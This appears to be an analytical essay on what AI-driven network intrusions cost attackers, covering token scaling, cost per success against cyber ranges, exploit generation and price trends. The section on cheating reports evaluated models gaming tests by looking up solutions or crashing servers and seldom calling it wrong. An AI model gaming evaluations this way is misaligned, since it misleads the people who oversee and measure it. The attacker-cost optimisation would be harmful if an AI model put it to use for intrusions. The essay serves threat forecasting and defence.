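The constant c sets the scale, and the exponent β came out between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human twice as long takes an agent twice as many tokens if β = 1, and about 1.6 times as many if β = 0.7. In either case, tokens per hour of human work do not rise with the length of the task. If the law holds, an attacker whose agent replaces a week of expert labour pays no more per hour replaced than one whose agent replaces an afternoon, provided the agent succeeds.

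AISI roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week of work billions. These figures are best read as orders of magnitude, because they rise faster than the law allows. Tokens go up about a thousandfold between a minute and an hour, which is only 60 times as long. "The Last Ones" fits these estimates fairly well. If 20 hours of expert work takes at least 30 million tokens, the law implies that a one-hour task takes a minimum of 1.5 million to 3.7 million.

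More capable models can need far fewer tokens than the rule of thumb predicts. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. These tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so under the rule they should have needed several times as many tokens.

The time a human needs is also a poor guide to the cost of any single job. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.32 (1 would be perfect agreement) between experts' difficulty ratings and the tokens that agents used on 500 programming tasks. Almost 7% of the tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because AISI looked at the cheapest successful run on tasks whose lengths varied far more. An attacker can use human time to distinguish a job that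 needs thousands of tokens from one that needs millions, but not to predict whether a given job will take two million or six million.

Tokens are only one of the limits on agents in long tasks. If they were the only limit, a β of 1 or less would mean that 20 times the budget extended the horizon at least 20-fold. In the AISI results, it grew about sevenfold. Some of the shortfall may come from the lack of very long tasks in the test, but some of it is probably because agents lack the skill to complete long tasks.

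### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues examined six models on HealthBench, a set of medical questions on which a model cannot test its answers. All six stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added 0.3 points.

Longer runs don't always help, even when the model can test its work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. More than nine in ten of the unsuccessful runs ended before the tokens ran out, because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

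Weaker models stop benefiting from extra budget sooner. On "The Last Ones", Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before the end of its budget. Mythos Preview's progress also levelled off, but only after it had completed most of the steps. MIRI found plateaus among models from every period it examined. AISI found no plateau on its ranges, but there may be one beyond the largest budget anyone has tried. METR (2026) judges that on most tasks today, returns from extra spending diminish sooner for agents than for humans. If that is true of hacking, an attacker who has spent past a certain point would do better to hire an expert than to buy more tokens.

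Kassianik and colleagues found that extra spending soon stopped helping much in defensive work, where agents answered questions about past attacks by searching recorded network data. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although the same model had gained ten points from a larger budget on attack puzzles. The researchers think this is because investigation depends more on choosing the right searches than on long reasoning. The result covers only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that cheaper tokens may not help attackers and defenders equally.

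A better model can raise success rates that have stopped improving with more spending. The success rate on Irregular's easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on the medium ones from 15% to 30%.

### Cheating and missing defenders

An agent that works for longer has more time to find a way to cheat on the test. All five leading models that AISI checked tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, searched its old records and found that models had looked up solutions on the internet or crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

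AISI has people read the transcripts behind its published results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. Asking the models can't replace this review, because they often don't admit that cheating is wrong. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models described their own cheating as wrong in fewer than half of cases. How much cheating matters for real attacks depends on the kind. If an agent passes a test by finding a published walkthrough, the result isn't useful to a criminal, because nobody has published a walkthrough of a particular company's network. But criminals would want an agent that can find a way into a machine that the test's designers hadn't planned.

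A larger gap between tests and reality is that AISI's ranges have no active defenders and do not penalize agents for setting off alarms. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 against a simulated company network of 13 machines with and without an opponent. Without one, the attacker won in 4 hours 11 minutes in its better session. With a second copy of Opus 4.6 defending the network, the attacker still won but needed 12 hours 9 minutes. A smaller model defending the network held the attacker up for only 4 hours 45 minutes. These are single runs, but they suggest that a capable defender can make an attack much more expensive even without stopping it.

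A larger token budget can lower an attacker's odds of success when the victim is monitoring for intrusions. If an agent has a 90% chance of staying undetected over each 10 million tokens it uses, it has a 35% chance of staying undetected over 100 million tokens and a 4% chance over 300 million.

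## What a successful attack costs

A larger budget per run raises an agent's chance of success, but it also raises the bill for every run that fails. The cost per success takes both into account. If an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once:

cost per success = C / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) names this measure and uses it to compare models with one another and with people. It assumes that a human expert succeeds almost every time, so the expert's cost is the pay for the hours the job takes. A model with expensive tokens can still have the lowest cost per success. The paper priced problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, with a human expert taking over any problem where that cost less. A correct answer cost $2.03 on average with OpenAI's o3-mini and $10.67 with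 Llama-3.3-70B, whose tokens were cheaper.

In hacking tests, a success rate that sounds harmless can hide a low price. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from its tests of a leading model:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average attempt | Average successful attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

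Successful runs cost less than failed ones because an agent stops when it reaches its goal, while a failing agent continues until it reaches its limit. Counting only the successful runs would put the cost of the second challenge at $7 instead of $965.

The cost per success is an average, so an attacker may have to spend more. When p is small, someone who spends that amount has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A 95% chance costs about three times as much, or roughly $670 and $2,850 in these two examples.

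Irregular also wants testers to state how much they spent on tasks that no model solved. If many attempts all fail, the true cost per success is at least a third of the total spent, at the 95% confidence level. A task still unsolved after $10,000 therefore probably costs more than $3,300 to solve, while one abandoned after $2 may cost less than a dollar.

### The cheapest point to stop

An attacker can lower the cost per success by choosing when to abandon a run. Raising the token limit on each run lowers this cost at first, then increases it as more of the money goes to runs that won't succeed. In AISI's example, raising the limit from 2 million to 50 million tokens increases a model's success rate from 5% to 30%. The table assumes that the success rate follows the log-linear law and that a run stops as soon as it succeeds.

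| Token limit per run | Success rate | Tokens used per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 36 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 51 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 129 million |

Counting failed runs, a successful attack takes the fewest tokens when each run is limited to about 3 million, even though more than nine in ten runs then fail. With the highest limit, runs succeed far more often, but each success takes over three times as many tokens.

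In general, a run is worth continuing as long as its next dollar buys a better chance of success than the average dollar does:

continue while h > p / C

Here h is the chance that a run that has not yet succeeded will succeed with the next dollar spent. If a success costs $200 on average, each dollar buys an average 0.5% chance of success, and an attacker should give up on a run once h falls below 0.5%.

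Stopping attempts early can save an attacker a lot of money. In Irregular's network challenge, attempts cost $40.18 on average, but successful ones cost only $7.15. If every success had come within the first $10 of spending, an attacker who stopped all attempts at that point would have paid at most about $240 per success, a quarter of the actual figure.

But the token limit that is cheapest across a set of tasks may be too low for a particular target, because most cheap successes come from easy tasks. No model has finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an attacker who stopped each attempt at 3 million could have kept paying for new attempts without ever completing the attack.

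Even long runs are fairly cheap. In the March 2026 study, AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and always less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost from under $1 on the easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

### Puzzles and simulated networks

Some of the lowest measured costs come from the Cybench puzzles, and they are lower than the published prices suggest. Kassianik and colleagues ran each puzzle three times, but their price per solved puzzle divides the bill for all three rounds by the average number solved in one round. Their $1.16 for GPT-5.5 is therefore the price of three attempts at each puzzle. The spending limits confirm this. DeepSeek v4 Pro had a limit of $0.75 per attempt, and its total bill of $64.58 would have exceeded that limit if it had covered only one round. Dividing each bill by the number of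 successful attempts gives about a third of the published price:

| Model | Success rate | Published price per solved puzzle | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | $1.06 |

The correction leaves the ranking unchanged. These averages are still a poor guide to the cost of solving hard puzzles. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and a model solves one puzzle 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. If it attempts both equally often, the average cost per success is about $2.20, but solving the second puzzle costs $100 on average.

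A model that refuses to carry out attacks will have a success rate of zero whether or not it has the skill. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, so the tests didn't measure how well it could have done.

Attacking a whole network costs more. Opus 4.6 never finished "The Last Ones" in the runs that AISI priced at about $85, so the cost of a complete attack with that model is unknown.

The best recent figures come from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) stresses another difference from "The Last Ones": the builders did not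 plant a way in. The agents had to find their own, and some built or repaired tools as they went.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

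When nearly every run succeeds, a success costs little more than an attempt. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would raise the estimated cost per success from $168 to about $216. A bigger uncertainty is that $168 is a median. The cost per success depends on the mean, which a few very long runs could push well above the median. An attacker also can't count on matching GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

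Three conditions of the test made success cheaper or easier than it would be for most attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model access AISI had not intended. It is unclear how much money the error saved, so $168 is best read as a low estimate for a network of this kind.

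Even so, the change between models was abrupt. As far as AISI could measure, no amount of spending produced a successful attack with GPT-5.6 Sol. A success cost about $429 with GPT-6 Astra and well under half of that with GPT-6.2 Astra. That drop was much larger than the 20% cut in token prices.

### Flaws in real software

Attackers can look for flaws in their own copy of a program, where a failed attempt costs them only compute. C/p, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, is therefore a good guide to what they will pay, as long as the estimate of p includes failed attempts.

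Anthropic spent $20,000 searching OpenBSD with Mythos Preview, in about a thousand runs of about $20 each. The search produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. If there were about 40, the average cost was roughly $500 per finding. But anyone who wanted a flaw as serious as the most serious one found had to pay the full $20,000.

A flaw is of little use to an attacker without an exploit. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could write exploits too, including one for a web browser that combined four separate vulnerabilities. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, measured the cost of writing exploits. He gave agents a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and set them six scenarios with different goals and protections. The agents wrote more than 40 working exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios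 and Opus 4.5 in four.

Heelan made ten runs per agent and limited each run to 30 million tokens. That many tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5, so ten runs would cost at most about $300. The limit was more than enough for every scenario except the hardest, where GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens and just over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working in parallel and puts the true cost, counting the other runs, at closer to $150.

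These prices may not apply to larger targets. QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at most a tenth as complex. But Heelan's budget ran out before the models stopped finding solutions, so the tests did not reach the limit of what the models could do.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test of AI models on real systems, including phones, routers, databases and web services. Irregular leaves the systems' normal defences in place where the test setup allows, adds no flaws, and doesn't tell the models where to look. A model succeeds only if it retrieves a hidden value that it could not reach without breaking in.

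Irregular published success rates for this test but no prices. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. If attempts with the two models had cost the same, the newer model's cost per success would have been 60% lower. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper at equal token prices, so the fall may have been larger. But cost per success also includes spending on failed attempts, and most of the money may have gone to the 140 challenges that GPT-6 Astra failed.

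One success may also be only part of an attack. GPT-6 Astra ran its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. An attacker targeting an ordinary browser would also have to find a second flaw to get past the sandbox, which would add to the cost.

Cost figures for attacks on real software also go out of date quickly. Once the maker fixes a flaw, an exploit for it stops working on updated systems, and once someone publishes a flaw, the next attacker doesn't have to pay to find it. Irregular therefore considers two models comparable only if it tests them on the same version of the challenges at the same time.

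### Agents and human experts

After AISI reported Mythos Preview's first complete attacks in April 2026, two very different estimates of their cost appeared, and both were probably too high. The larger, from Drew Breunig, was $12,500 per attempt. Crosley (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that Breunig mistakenly priced AISI's full limit of 100 million tokens at $125 per million, the rate for Mythos Preview's output. Input cost only $25 per million, and agents process far more input than output.

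AISI's figure for Opus 4.6 shows the size of the mistake. A run of 100 million tokens costs $85, or 85 cents per million, although Opus 4.6's listed prices were $5 per million tokens for input and $25 for output. The average can be that far below the input price only if most of the input came from the cache. Mythos Preview's listed prices were five times as high, which suggests about $425 a run, or roughly a thirtieth of Breunig's figure. Crosley also estimates a few hundred dollars.

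In *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley argued that a human expert would have completed "The Last Ones" for less than Mythos Preview did. He took the $80 cost of Opus 4.6's best run, multiplied it by five for Mythos Preview's higher prices, and roughly doubled the result because the later steps take more tokens. This gave $880 per run. With 3 successes in 10 runs, each success would have cost about $2,900. AISI had estimated that an expert would need 14 hours, which would cost $1,750 to $2,660 at British rates of $125 to $190 an hour.

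The doubling looks like a mistake. The Opus run had already used 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview had the same limit, so Mythos Preview could not have used twice as many. AISI has since raised its estimate of the human expert's time to 20 hours, which makes the expert more expensive too.

| Calculation | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowley's original | $880 | 3 in 10 | about $2,900 | $1,750–2,660 |
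| With the token limit and 20 hours of human work | $425 | 3 in 10 | about $1,400 | $2,500–3,800 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | $425 | 6 in 10 | about $700 | $2,500–3,800 |

On the corrected figures, the model was probably cheaper than the expert from the start, although the April results could not prove it. With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, which puts the cost per success between about $650 and $6,000. The May results are more convincing because even at the bottom of their range, a success rate of 26%, each success would have cost about $1,600.

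Later models have widened the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $168 would pay for about an hour of an expert's time at Bowley's rates, so an expert would have to break into Zero Energy in about an hour to match it. The difference can be even greater on a single task. Crosley cites a puzzle that took an expert about 12 hours and that GPT-5.5 solved in just over 10 minutes for $1.73, though that price covers one successful run and excludes any failed ones.

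Bowley also considered the human more reliable. That was true in April, but the advantage is much smaller now that AI has succeeded in all twelve runs on a harder network. His comparison favors the human by assuming that the expert always succeeds. It also uses the hourly rates of legitimate British consultants. A criminal may have to pay more for an expert willing to break the law, or may find a cheaper one abroad.

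### Costs that the tests leave out

Most of these figures are bills for tokens. A fuller account of what an attacker pays would look like this:

cost per successful attack = F / N + (C + H) / p + M

F is the one-off setup cost, which the attacker can spread over N successful attacks. H is the cost of people and infrastructure for each attempt, and M is the cost of turning a successful intrusion into money.

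Setting up includes writing the software that runs the agent and researching potential victims. A setup cost of $10,000 is too much for many people who want to carry out a single attack, but spread over a thousand attacks, it adds only $10 to each. Irregular expects the effect to differ between attackers. A skilled group that invests in good tools may pay less per attempt than the testers did, while a novice who can't reproduce the testers' software will pay more.

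The people and infrastructure can already cost more than the tokens. Crosley describes how an Anthropic researcher had a model turn the public details of a Chrome fix into a working exploit. The model worked for eight hours and cost $20.40. The researcher spent only 20 minutes on it, but at Bowley's rates that time would cost $42 to $63.

Staying hidden is harder to price, because it changes p as well as H. An intruder who has to start again after every mistake pays far more than one who can retry a single step. Suppose an attack has three stages, and each attempt at a stage costs $50 and succeeds 30% of the time. The attack costs an average of $500 if the attacker can repeat each stage until it works, but about $2,600 if any failure sends the attacker back to the beginning.

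Heelan cautions that his experiments are less informative about work inside a live network, where a wrong move can get the agent thrown out and ruin the operation. He suggests watching whether companies manage to sell agents that run other companies' computer systems without supervision, since those agents would also have to avoid irreversible mistakes.

AISI has run one exercise with realistic monitoring and a reported cost, on a copy of its own research platform. According to Crosley, a model found a five-step attack route for under £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alarm system did not flag any of the model's activity as a security event, but a more advanced monitor flagged some of its aggressive behaviour as abnormal. £150 might therefore be close to the full cost of finding a way through an organisation's defences if it has only the basic system. With the better monitor in place, an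 attacker might have to work more cautiously, or lose access and pay for a new way in.

The tests don't measure M, because they end before the point where a criminal would negotiate a ransom, find a buyer for stolen data or launder the proceeds. If collecting the money costs thousands of dollars, an attacker who pays $168 for the intrusion has little to gain from cheaper tokens.

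## How fast the price falls

An attacker who can't afford an attack today may only have to wait until the price falls. How long that takes depends on more than the listed price of a token. The price of a fixed level of performance is the least anyone has to pay to get a given result, such as a certain test score, with any model on the market. The price of the best model is what it costs to do the work with the strongest model available.

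The price per token can rise even as the cost of reaching a given score falls. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to do this in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The cost of reaching the score fell to roughly a third, but the number of tokens fell more than eightfold, so each token must have cost almost three times as much.

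### Token prices

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, fitted curves to 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026, sorted into three tiers by the price of a million input tokens. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the tier below $0.50 and every 1.55 years in the tier between $0.50 and $5. Above $5, Du found no clear decline, and the curve explained only 3% of the variation in prices. The curves for the two cheaper tiers are also weak, explaining 19% and 31% of the variation.

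Sorting models into tiers by price hides part of the fall. A model that drops below $5 leaves the top tier, so the average price in that tier can't go below $5. Du's example of a mid-tier decline starts with GPT-4 at $30, which belongs in the top tier by that definition.

Even so, developers' list prices for leading models have not fallen steadily. A million input tokens cost $30 with GPT-4 in March 2023, $5 with GPT-4o in May 2024, $5 with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and $25 with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The leading models now cost $8, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list and Anthropic. OpenAI charges $20 for GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that it offers only through a trusted-access programme. It cut the price of its middle tier from $4 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $2 for GPT-6 Sol, and has not changed it for the two versions since.

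Long hacking runs use mostly cached input, so their cost can change at a different rate from these headline prices. AISI's run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.5 cost $85. At Anthropic's list prices for that model, a mix of 96% cached input, 3% new input and 1% output would cost $88, so AISI's agents probably used something close to this mix. The table applies it to newer models and ignores the fees for storing text in the cache. Prices are in US dollars per million tokens.

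| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 25.00 | $88 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 | $176 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | $102 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | $83 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | $26 |

Input and output tokens cost 60% more with Fable 5.2 than with Opus 4.5, but a long run costs slightly less. An attacker using the best models therefore pays about as much for 100 million tokens as a year ago, but can do more with them.

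### The price of a fixed level of performance

In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks. The price per token of matching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. GPT-4 scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored 53% on the same questions at $0.12 per million tokens. Based on Epoch's fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score on these questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

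Prices fell fastest in the last year of the data, and Epoch doubted that this pace would last. The method also overstates the savings because it compares prices per token, and newer models often use more tokens on each question by writing out long reasoning before they answer.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by pricing whole benchmarks. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. Then they fitted this equation:

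log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The logit of a score S is ln(S / (1 − S)), which accounts for the 100% limit on scores. The variable t is time in years, and the coefficient β₂ measures how the price changes over time when the score stays the same. The main estimates cover only best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
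|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. The best-value column applies to attackers who shop around, while those tied to a single provider may see slower falls. Epoch AI's 2026 article also gives this range, as a very rough estimate. Gundlach and colleagues took their token counts from Epoch's benchmark data, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

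To find out how much of the fall came from better technology, the paper looks separately at open-weight models. Anyone can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The best-value open-weight models got about 4.6 times cheaper a year on both science and mathematics. Chips that do the same work for 30% less each year account for a factor of about 1.4. The paper attributes the remaining factor of about 3 to algorithmic progress, which includes better training data and more efficient model designs. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of models. Across all open-weight models, the price of reaching a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the uncertainty interval includes a possible price rise.

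Prices also fell faster for higher levels of performance. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest. If hacking follows the same pattern, the price of the newest abilities will fall fastest.

### The price of using the best model

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because record-setting models were larger and produced longer reasoning. On the science questions, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending. Spending mattered much less on mathematics and software repairs. The researchers warn that if these costs keep rising, access to the best performance may become concentrated among users with large budgets.

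In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the same is true of agents that carry out long tasks. He divided the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon to get an hourly rate that he could compare with a human's pay.

Ord used a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against the spending allowed per task. Each model's hourly cost was lowest at a certain task length, where it ranged from 40 cents to $40 depending on the model, and rose for longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour.

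He saw this as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents was rising exponentially. If so, practical use would lag further and further behind what the models could do in tests. But the chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the prices of the older o1.

Epoch AI replied to this and to Ord's broader argument that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, improves models mainly by teaching them to make use of longer outputs. Developers pay for training once, but users pay for longer outputs on every task. Ord also estimated that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch considers that figure shaky because it comes from the slopes of a few published charts, including one without numbers on its compute axis.

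Epoch agrees that the first users of a new ability may pay a great deal. It mainly objects that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best available when it came out, so the comparison can't show how cheap the same work becomes later. Suppose a job costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it. If prices fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

Ord and Epoch are mostly describing different prices, and both matter for attacks. Ord worries about the price of a new ability when it first appears, which a state agency has to pay if it needs the ability before its targets can adapt. Epoch describes how that price falls afterward, which matters more to a criminal who can wait a year or two.

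*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting ...* (2026) disputes Ord's calculation. It compares the cost of METR's test runs with what a human would charge for the same tasks. Successful runs near each leading model's 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a human would charge, and this share did not rise as horizons grew. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months.

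According to the article, Ord's method overstates hourly rates by a factor of 9 to 64. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the budget must cover those tasks, but Ord divides it by the shorter horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but his method requires a budget of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

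This is a strong objection, though the 3% leaves out failed runs, and at the 50% horizon there is one failure for every success. If failures cost six times as much as successes, as they roughly did in Irregular's network challenge, the full cost per success would be about 21% of the human's. The article still found no upward trend when failures were included. Ord's claim about hourly rates therefore looks doubtful, but the total cost of the most ambitious tasks is still rising. If an agent always costs 3% as much as a human and its horizon doubles every three months, the cost of the longest attack it can carry out also doubles every three months.

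### How long an attacker has to wait

Suppose an attack costs C today, an attacker can pay B, and the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of r each year. The attacker can afford the attack after t years:

t = ln(C / B) / ln(r)

| Yearly fall in price (r) | From $10,000 to $100 | From $168 to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 5 times | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
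| 10 times | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

The $168 is what AISI paid for a typical successful attack on its Zero Energy range with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The formula also shows that a richer attacker has a shorter head start when prices fall faster. An attacker with ten times as much money as another can afford the same attack 2.1 years earlier if prices fall threefold a year, but only one year earlier if they fall tenfold a year.

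This calculation applies only once some model can carry out the attack, because until then there is no starting cost C. It also covers only the cost of compute. If $60 of the $10,000 pays for people and infrastructure and doesn't change, the cost of compute has to fall from $9,940 to $40 to bring the total down to $100. At a fivefold fall each year, this takes 3.4 years instead of 2.9. If those other costs stay above $100, the attack never becomes affordable to someone with $100, however cheap tokens get.

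### What a tenfold fall buys

An attacker can also keep spending the same amount and get better results. In AISI's example of the log-linear law, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The gain from a tenfold increase in tokens is then:

(30 − 5) / log₁₀(50 / 2) = 25 / 1.4 ≈ 18 percentage points

If tokens become ten times cheaper, the money that bought 2 million tokens buys 20 million, and the success rate rises from 5% to about 23%. The result is the same if token prices stay level and a newer model needs a tenth of the tokens to reach each success rate. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, a tenfold fall takes between one year and about a year and a half. If the fall is threefold each year, it takes just over two years.

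The same money would also pay for ten separate attempts with 2 million tokens each. If all targets were equally hard and the attempts were independent, at least one attempt would succeed 40% of the time. The true figure is lower because real targets differ in difficulty.

Each further gain of 18 points requires another tenfold fall in price, and results eventually level off. MIRI found that models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget, so a weak model may never match a strong one, however cheap its tokens become.

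### What could slow or reverse the trend

Some current prices are introductory offers. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* shows the prices of Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon doubling on December 1, 2026, to $4 for input and $20 for output. The prices of several smaller Flash models will double in January 2027.

DeepSeek has also raised its prices. It previously listed its V4-Pro model at $0.435 for new input and $0.87 for output. By early September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed $0.66 and $1.98, with both prices doubling during peak hours on weekdays. Cached input became 6 times as expensive off-peak and 12 times as expensive at peak. AISI's estimate of $1.19 for a 100-million-token run with V4-Pro is therefore out of date for anyone who buys from DeepSeek. At the September prices, the run would cost at least $2.20, even if every token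 came from the cache.

A single price rise mostly delays attackers rather than stopping them. If prices otherwise fall fivefold a year, a doubling in price sets an attacker back about five months, or about seven and a half months if they fall threefold a year.

A lasting slowdown would matter more. According to *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, competition lowers prices only until they reach the competitive level, whereas technical progress could continue for longer. On the science questions, the 5.3-fold yearly fall combines factors of about 3.2 from algorithms, 1.4 from hardware and 1.2 from competition. On mathematics, competition contributed a factor of about 2.5. Without competition, prices for both would fall around 4.6-fold a year, and a $10,000 price would take three years to fall to $100.

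A chip shortage would slow the fall in prices further. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, better algorithms alone would still cut prices about threefold a year. If a shortage doubled the cost of hardware over a year, prices would fall only about 1.6-fold that year. Current pricing suggests that capacity is already tight at busy times. DeepSeek charges double at peak hours, and OpenAI takes 40% off for some models if the customer can wait up to eight hours. A criminal with no deadline can use the cheaper rate, but an agent probably can't pause for eight hours between steps during a live intrusion.

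Benchmarks may also overstate what small models can do, and so exaggerate how fast prices have fallen. Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them to imitate larger ones. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. There may also be a minimum size below which a model can't be a good general agent, regardless of how it is trained. For an attacker, this would mean that puzzles keep getting cheaper to solve while the price of breaking into an unfamiliar company network falls more slowly.

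### Whether hacking follows the general trend

None of these price studies includes a hacking test. The closest benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, where agents also use tools to work on real software. Its result is the least certain, with an interval running from a modest price increase to a 32-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues also had no record of past prices for cached input, a large part of the cost on that benchmark, so they used current prices.

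AISI's time horizons give a rough estimate of how fast the price of hacking with AI falls. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold a year. For the strongest models, using 20 times as many tokens extended the horizon about sevenfold. At that rate, a model from a year earlier would have needed about 15 times as many tokens to match the newer one. If horizons instead grew in proportion to tokens, it would have needed 6 times as many.

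Tokens became more expensive over this period. Using Epoch AI's weighting of three parts input to one part output, a million tokens cost $4.38 with GPT-4o in August 2024 and $10 with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, an increase of about 1.7 times a year. After dividing by this increase, the cost of a hacking task of fixed difficulty fell by a factor of roughly 3 to 9 a year.

That range overlaps with the general estimate of 5 to 10, but it is only a plausibility check. It leaves out caching and assumes that older models would have kept improving with more tokens. Many stopped improving early, so the true fall was probably larger for the hardest tasks. Until someone tracks the cost of the same hacking tasks over several years, a threefold fall each year is a cautious assumption and a fivefold fall is a reasonable one.

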